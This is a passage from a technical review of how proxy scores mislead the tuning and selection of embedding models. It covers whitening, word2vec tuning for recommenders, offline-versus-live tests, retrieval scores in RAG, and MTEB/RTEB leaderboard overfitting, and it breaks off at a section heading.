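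Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) found the same freedom in a type of recommendation model in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* In an extreme case, one of the equally good solutions gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. A different penalty in the training formula makes the solution unique. Bouhsine adds that the freedom disappears if training itself keeps the vectors at length 1, as is common for current text-embedding models.

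Carrington and colleagues used this freedom to raise the score. They took finished vectors of 300 numbers and let a program search for the 300 scale factors, one per dimension, that gave the best agreement with human ratings. They also tried a fixed rule that amounts to whitening without centring. The table gives rank correlations with the ratings:

| Vectors and test | Original | Whitened without centring | Scale factors optimised |
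| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, WordSim-353 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| word2vec, WordSim-353 | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| GloVe, SimLex-999 | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.560 |
| word2vec, SimLex-999 | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.583 |

A rough calculation shows how much luck could contribute. Suppose that the program scores a pair of words x and y by the dot product of the rescaled vectors:

score = λ₁²x₁y₁ + λ₂²x₂y₂ + … + λ₃₀₀²x₃₀₀y₃₀₀

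Choosing the factors λ is then a linear regression with 300 weights. Even if the ratings were pure noise, a regression with p weights on n pairs would on average explain p/(n − 1) of their variance. For WordSim's 353 pairs, that is 300/352, or 85 percent. The weights are the squares of the factors, so they can't be negative. This roughly halves the explained variance, but the factors would still reach a correlation of about 0.65 with random ratings. These figures are only a guide, because the cosine also divides by the lengths of the vectors.

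That makes the gain on WordSim largely selection noise. On SimLex's 999 pairs, random ratings would give a correlation of only about 0.39, yet the gains there were larger. Some of that improvement may be real, since some dimensions could matter more than others for strict similarity. Carrington and colleagues say that such vectors would need cross-validation before use, and a gain due to luck would mostly vanish in that test.

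Whitening would pass this check. It uses only the averages and covariances of the vectors, so it can't fit chance patterns in the ratings, and its gain also appears on other sets of sentence pairs. With a larger STS-B, the 24-point gain would remain and sentiment accuracy would be just as low. This is proxy–goal mismatch, because an even spread of cosines raises the score but isn't needed for sentiment classification.

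Carrington and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several training runs can have a similar, though smaller, effect to fitting scale factors. The runs may reach different but equally good solutions, and the developer keeps the one whose cosines happen to score best on the test.

### Whitening newer models

Later tests mostly confirm the loss in classification. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, tried five kinds of whitening on eight models. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 84.5 to 77.3 percent for an OpenAI embedding model and from 81.5 to 66.2 percent for the language model LLaMA. Part of LLaMA's loss may come from a lack of data. Its vectors have 4,096 numbers, but one dataset has only 3,777 examples, too few to estimate the variance in every direction if the covariances came from those examples alone. Whitening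 also did not raise the similarity scores of models already trained specifically for embeddings.

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) found in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* that full whitening lowered the mean score of all five models they tested, by 0.6 to 5.2 points over several hundred tasks. They computed the averages and covariances from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, so a lack of data can't explain the losses. Removing only the component along the average vector did better, changing the mean scores by between −0.05 and +0.69 points. In a larger test of this milder step, 29 of 38 models clearly improved on classification and none clearly got worse. The share that improves among all models is probably lower, because Ren and colleagues chose to include models with a large average vector, which benefit most.

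Whitening has done better on search tasks. In *REZE*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) whitened four embedding models after fine-tuning them on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples. On finance and chemistry, where the scores came largely from classification, scores fell in all twelve comparisons for each subject, in one case from 0.77 to 0.44. On programming code, where all the tasks were search tasks, scores rose in ten of twelve comparisons, usually by about 0.01 to 0.02.

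In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found gains on both kinds of task. They took vectors from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model not trained for embeddings, and used whitening to shorten them from 896 numbers to 448. The similarity score rose from 63.0 to 67.2, the search score from 27.3 to 32.9 and classification accuracy from 69.2 to 69.6 percent. Classification accuracy may not have fallen because the shortening discarded the directions with the least variance, which full whitening enlarges. A filter that Wu and colleagues built from the model's own parameters gave a higher search score, 34.7.

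How much whitening helps also depends on the original vectors. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) describes a system that matches sounds to text and standardises each dimension of the text vectors without rotating them. When the text model received bare captions, the average cosine between two captions was 0.946, and standardising raised the share of searches with the right result in the top ten from 47.5 to 59.0 percent. With the input format the text model was built for, the average cosine was only about 0.6, and standardising raised the share by only 3.3 points, from 59.3 to 62.6 percent.

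## Evidence from working recommendation and retrieval systems

The strictest test of a proxy is whether the configuration it selects benefits real users. Chamberlain and colleagues ran this test by tuning word2vec for hit rate on stored data, then trying a tuned model on Twitter's users.

### Tuning word2vec for the hit rate

Four of their six datasets, covering music, shopping and news, came from the first recommender grid search, by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues. The other two came from Twitter and recorded which accounts people followed and whose posts they shared. Their search covered vector length, window, exponent, number of negative samples and learning rate. It also included CBOW, a version of word2vec that predicts the centre item from the average of its neighbours' vectors. Each search began with nine quasi-random configurations and continued with Bayesian optimisation.

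The team searched under three conditions. In the first, each run could take as long as it needed, usually about 100 passes. In the second, no run could take longer than one with word2vec's default settings. In the third, the search had a similar time limit but saw only a tenth of the sequences, and the team then trained on the full data with the winning settings. The table gives the hit rate (HR@10, in percent):

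| Dataset | Default settings | No time limit | Time limit | Settings from a 10% sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30Music | 3.50 | 14.77 | 12.92 | 12.53 |
| Deezer | 4.53 | 11.11 | 8.35 | 8.86 |
| Online shop | 20.23 | 25.80 | 26.73 | 22.69 |
| News site | 3.20 | 26.55 | 15.83 | 7.50 |
| Twitter follows | 10.47 | 16.95 | 14.61 | 13.01 |
| Twitter retweets | 4.45 | 6.09 | 4.74 | 5.51 |
| Average gain over default | | 221% | 138% | 91% |

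The news site raises these averages, and the median gains are about 104, 62 and 60 percent. Its best configuration without a time limit used a window of 90 and 131 negative samples, which would be impractical for most large services. On the shop data, the search with a time limit found a better configuration than the unlimited search did. Longer training may have hurt performance on this data, or the unlimited search may have missed good settings.

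Chamberlain and colleagues don't describe a separate validation set, so they may have chosen the best settings using the same test cases on which they report results. That would inflate the hit rates of the chosen settings, but only slightly. On 30Music, with up to 100,000 test cases, the gain is 11.3 points and the standard error is about 0.1 points.

Searching on a sample was less reliable than the average suggests. On three datasets, CBOW scored higher on the sample, although skip-gram did better on the full data. On Deezer, relying on the sample would have given a hit rate of 5.78 percent instead of 8.86 percent. The team therefore advises trying both the best CBOW configuration and the best skip-gram configuration on the full data. The last column of the table assumes this step.

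The winning exponents also call for some caution, since the best value for Twitter follows was −0.27 without a time limit and 0.80 with one. When the team varied the exponent around the settings found on the samples, 0 was the best value or close to it on all six datasets. The negative exponents that won the earlier grid search may therefore matter less than they seemed to.

### A proxy that rewarded predicting the same item again

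Chamberlain and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the earlier proxy. When a listener plays a song twice in a row, the item to predict is the same as the one before it. A vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so these cases counted as hits however bad the embedding was. They dropped these cases because a recommender would never suggest the item the user has just chosen.

With default settings, the hit rate on 30Music was 11.16 percent in the earlier study and 3.50 percent in the later one. The later figure was also lower on Deezer and the shop data, by 3.6 and 2.0 points, but about the same on the news site. If repeats make up a share s of the cases and the hit rate on the others is h, then

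observed hit rate = s + (1 − s) × h

and repeats in about 8 percent of the cases would explain the whole difference on 30Music. But the two studies also differed in vector length (50 against 100), in the test cases and in the software that looked up neighbours. The later study subsampled popular items more strongly as well, which by its own account can raise the hit rate by up to half on some datasets. That would hide part of the drop from removing repeats, so the difference between the two default scores doesn't measure the flaw.

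The flaw probably had little effect on the choice of settings, because every configuration got the same free hits, which left their ranking unchanged. It did make tuning look less effective in relative terms. On 30Music, the best hit rate was 2.1 times the default in the earlier study and 4.2 times in the later one, although the gains in points were similar (12.6 and 11.3). The free hits would matter more in a comparison between word2vec and a program that never suggests the current song.

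### The live trial at Twitter

Chamberlain and colleagues tuned word2vec's settings on one two-thousandth of Twitter's data. They then trained account embeddings with the tuned and default settings and used the nearest neighbours as candidates for Twitter's "Who To Follow" list. The follow rate was 14.8 percent higher with the tuned settings. The team knew of no larger gain from tuning this part of the system.

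The result is good evidence that tuning on a proxy can serve the goal, even when the search uses only a tiny sample. It is much weaker evidence about how far to tune. The trial compared one tuned model with one default model, so it can't show whether the follow rate kept rising throughout the search. A configuration with a somewhat lower hit rate might have attracted more follows, and further tuning might have lowered the follow rate again. The default settings were also easy to beat, because their hit rates were so far below the best that even a rough proxy would probably have identified better ones. Chamberlain and colleagues give neither the number of users in the trial nor a margin of error.

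### Offline scores against clicks and sales

To learn how far a proxy can be trusted, a developer has to test several configurations live. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the usual practice as a funnel, in which easily computed offline scores remove most candidates and only a few reach a live experiment. Such an experiment can take weeks and may need millions of users to detect a small effect. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that academic researchers rarely have access to live experiments.

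Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested offline metrics against online results on the German shopping site OTTO. They trained a single model to predict both clicks and orders, with an adjustable weight between the two, so they could compare several variants without training a model for each. For two weeks, five groups of users got recommendations made with five different weights, for a total of about 26.5 million impressions. The main offline score was Recall@20, the hit rate within the top twenty recommendations.

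A 1 percent rise in Recall@20 was associated with a 0.9 percent rise in the live click rate, but a 0.2 percent fall in the share of clicks that led to an order. Tuning on Recall@20 would therefore have been a mistake for a developer who wanted more orders per click. A different offline score, the share of correctly predicted clicks that ended in an order, predicted orders per click. The product of the two offline scores predicted the number of items sold, and favouring clicks sold more items overall.

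These relations are statistically clear, but they rest on only five values of each offline score. The five groups differed only in the weight, so steady trends may explain the relations, as with Chiu and colleagues' nine windows. The experiment doesn't show that Recall@20 would rank five separately tuned embeddings correctly.

An older experiment compared more varied systems. In *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, Peska (2018) scored 800 variants of a Czech travel agency's recommender offline. Some used word2vec trained on the sequences of tours that people viewed, some used doc2vec trained on tour descriptions, and others compared attributes such as price and destination. Twelve variants with especially high or low offline scores then ran for a month on 4,287 users.

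Among users who had viewed no more than five tours, the published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.35 between click rate and nDCG@100, an offline ranking score. With only twelve variants, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The variant with the highest nDCG@100, a word2vec model, had the fifth-highest click rate, 0.82 percent. The variants with the highest and lowest click rates, 1.12 and 0.56 percent, had the same nDCG@100 of 0.21. Both compared attributes, but only the one with the higher click rate could suggest tours that a user had already seen. Peska suspects that the other showed users too few familiar tours.

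So repeated items were apparently useful on the travel site, where someone planning a holiday may well return to the same tour several times before booking. Chamberlain and colleagues were right to remove repeated items from their test, because suggesting an account that someone already follows is pointless.

The proxy's usefulness also depended on the user. For people who had viewed 16 or more tours, the ranking scores correlated negatively with clicks, a reversal that an average over all users would not show. This may be because these users had already seen the obvious choices.

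Earlier trials had mixed results too. *Document Embeddings vs. Keyphrases vs. Terms* (2019) cites a job site where doc2vec beat weighted word counts offline and then drew 8 percent more clicks in a live test. It also cites an algorithm that was the best on one news site and the worst on another, so even a live result may not transfer to other sites. Offline tests don't always agree with one another either. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) compared scores on sparse and dense records of user behaviour, and found that their agreement depended strongly on the dataset and the testing method.

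### Retrieval for language models

Many language models now answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation. A program finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and gives them to the language model, which writes the answer. The developer has to choose an embedding model, a passage length and the number of passages to retrieve. The goal is a correct answer, but scoring the retrieved passages takes far less computation than generating and grading an answer to every question with every configuration.

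Developers therefore often tune the search on its own. *Healthier LLMs* (2026), a study of public-health questions, tried ten values for the weight of embeddings in a combined search and kept the one with the best retrieval score. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) ran its grid search without the neural network that came after the search step, because retraining the network would have taken about 10,000 seconds for each combination of settings and each split of the data. The study explicitly assumes that the settings would rank in the same order with the network in place.

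### Ranking scores in place of running code

Khatry, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *TSTR*, checked a similar assumption. Their system uses a language model to write code from a plain English description, and giving the model a few solved examples first helps. The system uses embeddings to pick the examples whose descriptions are closest to the new one. But similar descriptions can need quite different code, so the team trained a small neural network to adjust the embeddings until close descriptions also had similar code.

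Khatry and colleagues tuned the network's size using triplet accuracy as a proxy for the direct test, which was to generate code with every size and run it. Each triplet had a new description and two solved examples, and the example with the more similar code counted as related. They drew the unrelated examples either at random or from descriptions that sounded similar but had different code.

With the harder triplets, the proxy score rose and fell with the share of generated programs that produced the right result. Both were lower for networks that were too small or too large, so the team could use the triplets to choose the size. This relation did not hold for random triplets. The unadjusted embeddings scored very well on them but were poor at the distinctions that matter for choosing examples. Shahmirzadi and colleagues' random patent pairs were misleading in the same way.

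The team tested the proxy on only one of its three programming languages, with 500 test programs. There the adjusted embeddings reached 55 percent and the unadjusted ones 54, each with a standard error of about two points. The triplets may be good enough to rule out a bad network size, but such small differences in the final result can't show that they pick the best one.

### How well retrieval scores predict good answers

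The usual retrieval scores assume a human reader who skips irrelevant results, but a language model processes every passage it is given, and a misleading one can make its answer wrong. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six models one relevant passage together with four irrelevant ones. In one condition, the irrelevant passages rarely led the model to answer when shown alone, and in the other they usually did. Standard retrieval scores are the same for both conditions, but accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower in the second. The paper also cites evidence that strong search systems return more misleading irrelevant passages than weak ones do. The benefit of a better embedding model could therefore be partly offset by the misleading passages it returns.

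They then drew ten random sets of five passages for each question and ranked the sets by nDCG and by answer quality. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.24 to 0.75 across the six models and five datasets. These figures probably overstate how useful nDCG would be for tuning. Half of the sets contained no relevant passage, and an answer could count as correct only if its set contained one. Recognising such sets is easier than ranking two good embedding models. A new score that subtracts points for distracting passages correlated better with answer quality than nDCG did for all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

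Other studies report correlations in a similar range. *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* (2025) found correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 between retrieval measures and response quality. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026), claim recall had a correlation of nearly 0.7 with human ratings of the answers. Claim recall measures how many statements from a reference answer the retrieved passages support, so it is more closely tied to answer quality than a count of relevant passages is.

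Some differences in retrieval hardly affect the generated answers. Systems with large collections often use a fast approximate search that misses some of the true nearest neighbours. *ANN Search* (2026) varied the share of true neighbours found from 40 to 100 percent. On three sets of questions, the similarity between generated and reference answers changed by at most 1.2 percent on the paper's main measure. However, this measure compares whole texts, so a wrong date or name may barely change the score.

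Arabzadeh, Drozdov and colleagues (2026), in *Can QPP Choose the Right Query Variant?*, tested directly what happens when someone selects by a retrieval score. They took 56 questions, had a language model write 30 alternative wordings of each, and ran all of them through the full system. The answer score measures how many of the essential facts the answer covers. The table shows the results for a search with embeddings:

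| Wording used for each question | nDCG@5 | Answer score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.557 | 0.328 |
| The one with the highest nDCG@5 | 0.723 | 0.354 |
| The one with the highest answer score | 0.571 | 0.569 |

Choosing by nDCG@5 brought only 11 percent of the gain from choosing by the answer score, and 38 percent with a keyword search. The true shares are probably higher, because the best of 31 answer scores is partly luck and would be lower in a second run with the same wordings. But luck can't explain why large gains in nDCG@5 improved the answers so little. With either kind of search, some simple rules based on the rarity of a query's words led to better answers than choosing by nDCG@5, though with 56 questions that advantage could be chance.

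Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) compared 450 whole configurations in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*. Across matched configurations, nDCG@10 correlated at −0.01 with faithfulness, the extent to which the retrieved passages support the answer. The choice of embedding model accounted for 16 percent of the variance in nDCG@10 but less than 2 percent in faithfulness. Retrieval scores may still be useful for getting correct answers, since an answer can be faithful to the wrong passages. Each faithfulness score also came from few questions, which biases the correlation towards zero.

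The same study shows that the best configuration on a small collection may not be the best on a larger one. One configuration had the highest nDCG@10 with 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but another led from 25,000 documents onwards and was 13.7 percent ahead at 200,000. Tuning one setting at a time was also misleading. Judging by their separate gains, three changes should have raised nDCG@10 by 47 percent together, but they raised it by only 17 percent.

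In *An Analysis of Hyper-Parameter Optimization Methods for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Orbach, Eytan and colleagues at IBM (2025) measured answer correctness for all 162 configurations in a grid, on five datasets. The configurations varied in passage length, overlap, embedding model, number of passages retrieved and the language model that writes the answer. With these results, they could simulate different search methods and compare how quickly each found a good configuration. One method chose the embedding model, passage length and overlap by a retrieval score before considering answer correctness. It needed more tries than a method that first chose the language model, the setting with the largest effect on correctness.

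The proxy may have contributed to the delay, but tuning the wrong settings first explains at least part of it, since a method that used the same order but scored every step on answers was also slow. The retrieval score was still a flawed guide to passage length. It counted any passage from the right document as correct, even one that didn't contain the answer, so it couldn't show when short passages cut the answer off.

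Even with the full grid, the best configuration depended on how Orbach and colleagues graded the answers. When a language model judged correctness, the best configuration on every dataset used Llama to write the answers. When the score was the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the response, the best configurations used Granite or Mistral. This second score doesn't penalise extra text, so it can favour a model that writes more than the user needs.

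## Public benchmarks as a proxy shared by many developers

Many developers choose an embedding model from near the top of a public leaderboard, which ranks finished models by their scores on shared tests, instead of running a search of their own. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) the de facto reference leaderboard for such models. NVIDIA, which makes embedding models, notes that people without their own labelled data often use such benchmarks as proxies. It warns that this can lead to false confidence if the test data don't resemble the user's.

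Choosing from a leaderboard repeats the grid search on a larger scale. Each developer compares many variants and publishes the best one, and the user then picks the best of those. If 50 developers each compare 100 variants on the same public tests, the user gets something close to the best of 5,000 variants but sees only 50. Developers can also train on data chosen to raise the score, which a grid search can't do.

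Some papers disclose how they use the benchmark to make design decisions. Testing a 7-billion-parameter model on the first English version of MTEB takes over 200 GPU hours, so *Causal2Vec* (2025) compared design variants on 30 of the 56 datasets and reported results on all 56. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) used one of MTEB's retrieval datasets for validation. In *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, a developer who blogs as stephantul considers the main problem to be that people take many steps in private and disclose only the tricks that worked.

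### What MTEB measures and how it averages

The original benchmark, introduced in *MTEB* (2022), covered eight types of task and 112 languages. None of the more than 30 models it tested was best at everything. Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *MMTEB*, expanded it to over 500 tasks in more than 250 languages, from which they assembled several benchmarks. The second English version has 41 datasets of seven types:

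| Type | What the embedding is for | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | Finding the documents that match a query | nDCG@10 |
| Reranking | Putting a list of candidates in order | Mean average precision |
| Classification | Giving a simple classifier its input | Accuracy |
| Clustering | Grouping texts by subject | V-measure |
| Pair classification | Deciding whether two texts match | Average precision |
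| Sentence similarity | Agreeing with human ratings | Rank correlation |
| Summarisation | Rating summaries as people do | Rank correlation |

*Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) describes the two averages in use. Mean (Task) gives every dataset the same weight, while Mean (Task Type) gives every type the same weight. An invented benchmark with 19 datasets shows how they can disagree:

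| Model | Retrieval (10 datasets) | Classification (8) | Summarisation (1) | Mean (Task) | Mean (Task Type) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 80 | 30 | 66.8 | 56.7 |
| B | 58 | 79 | 36 | 65.7 | 57.7 |

Model A wins on the first average because it is better on 18 of the 19 datasets. Model B wins on the second because the single summarisation dataset makes up a third of the score. A third method, the Borda count, gives a model one point for every model it beats on each dataset, so Model A would win by 18 points to 1.

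Both averages give a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of nDCG, and they count similar datasets repeatedly. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) reports that five of the nine English clustering datasets belong to one highly correlated group. A plain average gives that group five ninths of the weight, although the other four datasets each measure something more distinct. The paper re-ranks the models with 15 methods and several selections of datasets, and only a few models stay near the top throughout. The steadiest model was Qwen3-Embedding-8B for classification and bilingual-embedding-large for English retrieval.

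The first English version has over 35 million test cases, so luck in individual cases matters little. But the datasets are a small sample of the tasks users might have. Suppose 100 models are equally good overall, and each model's score on a dataset varies independently around that dataset's average with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Over 41 datasets, the standard deviation of a model's mean is 3.5/√41, or 0.55 points, so the top model would be about 1.4 points above average by luck alone. More test cases in the same datasets wouldn't reduce this lead, and correlated datasets would make it larger.

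### Three causes of an inflated rank

A model can also rank too high because its training data contained the test cases, its training data resembled them, or its developer repeatedly used test scores to choose among variants. The table shows the evidence that identifies each cause. "Falls" means that the model's performance drops relative to models without the same advantage.

| Cause | Direct evidence | On new cases from the same source | On a new dataset |
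| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test cases in the training data | The same texts occur in both | Falls | Falls |
| Training data that resembles the tests | The list of training datasets | Stays high | Falls |
| Repeated selection on the test score | A record of every variant tried | Falls if the lead was luck, stays high if the settings suit the source | Falls |

A poor result on a new dataset is therefore not enough to identify the cause. The model may just be worse at the new subject, even if its benchmark score isn't inflated.

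Training on similar data is the hardest case to judge, because it's a real advantage for users whose texts resemble the training data and makes the comparison unfair mainly for everyone else. MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries, is a common source of training data and was also one of MTEB's tests. IBM's models had not trained on it but competing models had, so IBM's *Granite Embedding Models* (2025) gives an additional average without it. Enevoldsen and colleagues left it out of the second English version of MTEB, along with Natural Questions, another common training set.

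### How the maintainers check results and training data

*Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark's maintainers handle these problems. The leaderboard used to show scores that developers reported themselves, but it now uses a central collection of results. Each model needs a reference implementation that others can run, and maintainers and other contributors review the submissions. Every result includes the versions of the model, the datasets and the code, and fixed random seeds make clustering and classification repeatable.

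The reported scores were difficult to reproduce because of small differences in how the models are used. Some models use a prefix before both queries and passages, others only before queries, and some don't rescale their vectors. BGE, a family of embedding models, scored much lower than reported until the maintainers added support for its prefixes. For models that run only on a company's servers, reviewers still have to trust that the company keeps serving the same version.

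These checks confirm that a model really gets its published score. To show how much the score may owe to familiar data, the maintainers ask developers to disclose their training datasets and compute a zero-shot score:

z = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on) / (all datasets in the benchmark)

On the second English version, e5-mistral-7b-instruct trained on two of the 41 datasets, so its score, the share of datasets it did not train on, is 95 percent. On the older version, Chung and colleagues found that the highest-ranking models had trained on benchmark tasks.

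At first the leaderboard showed only models with a zero-shot score of 100 percent or with unknown training data. Users objected that this hid strong models whose developers had been honest about their training data, while models whose developers disclosed nothing stayed on the list. The maintainers then replaced the filter with a more gradual one. The score remains a rough guide because it depends on what developers disclose and counts only datasets in the benchmark, so a developer can generate training texts in the style of a test and still keep a perfect score.

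### Instructions as a setting to tune

Developers can also raise a model's score by changing the wording of its instruction, without changing the training data. MTEB lets them supply their own wording, so they can try many and submit the best. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found signs of this when they tried other wordings on six models. Most of the models had published scores above the median for these wordings. They call this "prompt hacking", but point out that it needn't be deliberate, since a developer may simply report the wording that worked best during development.

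Published scores can also be too low. The BGE models used the same search instruction for every task, including classifying the sentiment of tweets, and some of their scores were far lower than with other wordings of the instruction.

To see how far wording could change the ranking, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen gave each model in turn its best wording for every dataset. The other five models kept either their default wordings or their worst ones. The table shows the average rank by Borda count when the researchers repeatedly resampled the datasets and wordings:

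| Model | All use defaults | Own best, others default | Own best, others worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KaLM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| bge-large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| bge-base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| bge-small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Kostiuk and Enevoldsen base their finding that any of the six models can reach first place on the last column. Reaching first place this way requires control over the wording for all six models, which the writer of a biased comparison might have. The middle column is closer to what one developer can do on a leaderboard, and its gains are modest. The two smaller BGE models rise by about one place, and none of the three BGE models comes close to the top two. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen report that bge-large climbs from fifth to third, but that jump mostly disappears in the resampled ranks.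 All six models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Anyone who uses the same wording on similar texts gets part of the gain from a better instruction. This benefit is harder to judge when a program picks the instruction. *Ingot-8B-R3*, a leaderboard entry, is Qwen3-Embedding-8B with a router that selects an instruction for each task and switches on specialised components for groups of tasks. Reviewers can reproduce the score through the developer's servers, but the routing method is secret, so they can't check how closely the router fits the benchmark's own tasks.

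The benchmark may also make instructions look more useful than they are, because it tests each task separately. When Myntti and colleagues added distracting candidates that resembled the query, the models did worse. They recommend pooling several tasks, so that a model has to use the instruction to find the right kind of text.

### Rewriting the test texts

If a high score depends on the exact wording of the test texts, rewriting them should lower it. Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, had Google's language model Gemma 3 rewrite MTEB texts in eight ways. They repeated the rewriting with three random seeds and averaged the results. They tested 11 embedding models on 19 English datasets and 9 models on 13 multilingual ones, with four models in both groups.

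Scores fell on average by 8.4 points on the English data and by about 2 on the multilingual data. Much of the English drop came from translating the texts, which is an unreasonable test for a model meant only for English. Without the translations, the drops were 4.6 and 2.7 points.

Rankings changed too. NV-Embed-v2 fell from first place to fourth on the English data, and F2LLM-v2-4B took the lead. Frank and Afli measured agreement between the old and new rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that swap. Their averages, 0.555 for English and 0.761 for multilingual data, mean that about 78 and 88 percent of pairs kept their order:

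| Rewritings | Pairs in the same order, English | Multilingual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording: paraphrase, translation there and back, change of style | 87% | 91% |
| Length: expansion, summary, expansion then summary | 81% | 82% |
| Language: translation into one language, or into a different one for each text | 69% | 83% |

These figures come from comparing the rankings on each dataset separately, where models with nearly equal scores swap places easily. Random variation between the three runs explains only part of the changes, because the runs' rankings were closer to one another than to the original ranking.

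The lower scores are not evidence that the models had memorised the tests. When Frank and Afli kept only the datasets that each model had not trained on, according to MTEB's records, the average drops were 8.8 and 2.1 points, about the same as before. The rewriting may also make some tasks harder or change the right answer. Human raters gave the English rewritings an average of 4.1 out of 5 for quality. In a smaller check with sentence pairs, 88 to 96 percent of similarity ratings changed by no more than one point on a 0-to-5 scale.

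Frank and Afli warn that the method may favour models trained on text from language models, because the rewritten texts resemble that training data in style. Models trained only on human writing might look less robust than they are. A second rewriting model, Qwen3-8B, gave broadly similar results, though changes of length did less harm. But that check also used machine-written text. Consistent with the warning, Llama-Nemotron-8B, whose training included synthetic data, scored 2.5 points higher on expanded English texts than on the originals. But Qwen3-Embedding-8B was also trained on synthetic data, and changes of length lowered its English scores.

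### Private test sets

Keeping test data private prevents developers from tuning directly on it. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) presented a retrieval benchmark that combines public datasets with private ones, on which only the MTEB maintainers can run models. It mainly covers law, finance, healthcare and programming. The maintainers publish a description and a few samples of each private dataset, and promise not to release models trained on the private datasets.

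A private test set can still contain texts that developers have already seen. One of the private finance datasets combines text from two public collections, Alpaca and FiQA, with about 1,300 newly generated pairs. FiQA is also the source of the MTEB dataset that *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* used for validation.

The post suggests that a large drop from public to private scores is a sign of overfitting. In practice, nearly every model scores higher on the private data. In a table of January 2026 from Octen, a company that develops embedding models, all 18 models with both scores did better on the private datasets, by 10.4 points on average. The private tests are evidently easier, so only differences between models are informative. Six of the 18 show the range (scores are nDCG@10 times 100):

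| Model | Public score | Private score | Public rank | Private rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 79.5 | 81.6 | 1 | 2 |
| voyage-3-large | 74.3 | 82.8 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.1 | 78.4 | 5 | 8 |
| Cohere-embed-v4.0 | 65.3 | 79.4 | 9 | 5 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 58.1 | 66.9 | 12 | 17 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | 50.9 | 70.9 | 18 | 12 |

Octen made its 8B model by training Qwen3-Embedding-8B further, which allows a closer comparison. The extra training raised the public score by 6.4 points and the private score by 3.2, so about half of the public gain carried over to tests that Octen says it could not see. The difference seems to come from the second cause in the table above, training data that resembles the tests, because Octen had generated millions of training pairs for RTEB's four subjects and 20 languages. The private gain shows that the training also improved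 the model for such subjects.

stephantul compared two small multilingual models that had practically the same MTEB average, 47.23 and 47.24. On RTEB's public data they were also close, at 23.2 and 24.5, but on the private data they scored 36.6 and 43.7. A developer who relied on the public scores would have seen little reason to prefer the second model.

Such gaps may have causes other than overfitting. At launch, seven of the 13 private datasets were in languages other than English, compared with four of the 20 public ones (counting one that covers many languages). A model trained mainly on English could therefore rank lower on the private data than on the public data even if nobody had tuned it to the public tests.

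Octen also complained that some participants had access to the private datasets, and that some models outperformed others mainly on those datasets. Those participants may have tuned on the private data, but the same pattern would appear if their competitors had overfitted the public data. The maintainers responded by removing the private scores. MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page describes the removal as temporary. MTEB's code now computes the ranking from public datasets alone, so the private datasets, which were meant to reveal overfitting, no longer affect a model's rank.

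### How well the rankings hold up

An inflated score does little harm if it leaves the order of the models unchanged. When Enevoldsen and colleagues replaced the datasets of the first English MTEB with much smaller versions, the rank correlation between the models' old and new average scores was 0.97. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on particular test cases, though the new versions came from the same sources as the old ones.

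RTEB offers a harder test because its private datasets are different from its public ones. Across the 18 models in Octen's table, the rank correlation between public and private scores is about 0.83, and the same nine models are the top nine on both. A user who chose by public score would pick Octen-Embedding-8B, whose private score is 1.2 points below the best and 7.0 points above the average of the 18. That choice achieves about 85 percent of the possible gain over an average model.

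Among the top nine, however, the rank correlation is only 0.27. The public leaderboard helped rule out the weaker half of the models, but it ordered the rest poorly. Choosing between voyage-3-large and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, whose public scores differ by 1.2 points and private scores by 4.4, would require a test on the user's own documents.

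## Safeguards that have been tested

A developer can guard against a misleading score in several ways besides testing on the documents the embedding will serve. Most of the safeguards that researchers have tested work against selection noise. A mismatch between the proxy and the goal needs different safeguards, because a developer can detect it only by measuring the goal.

### Separate data for selection and testing

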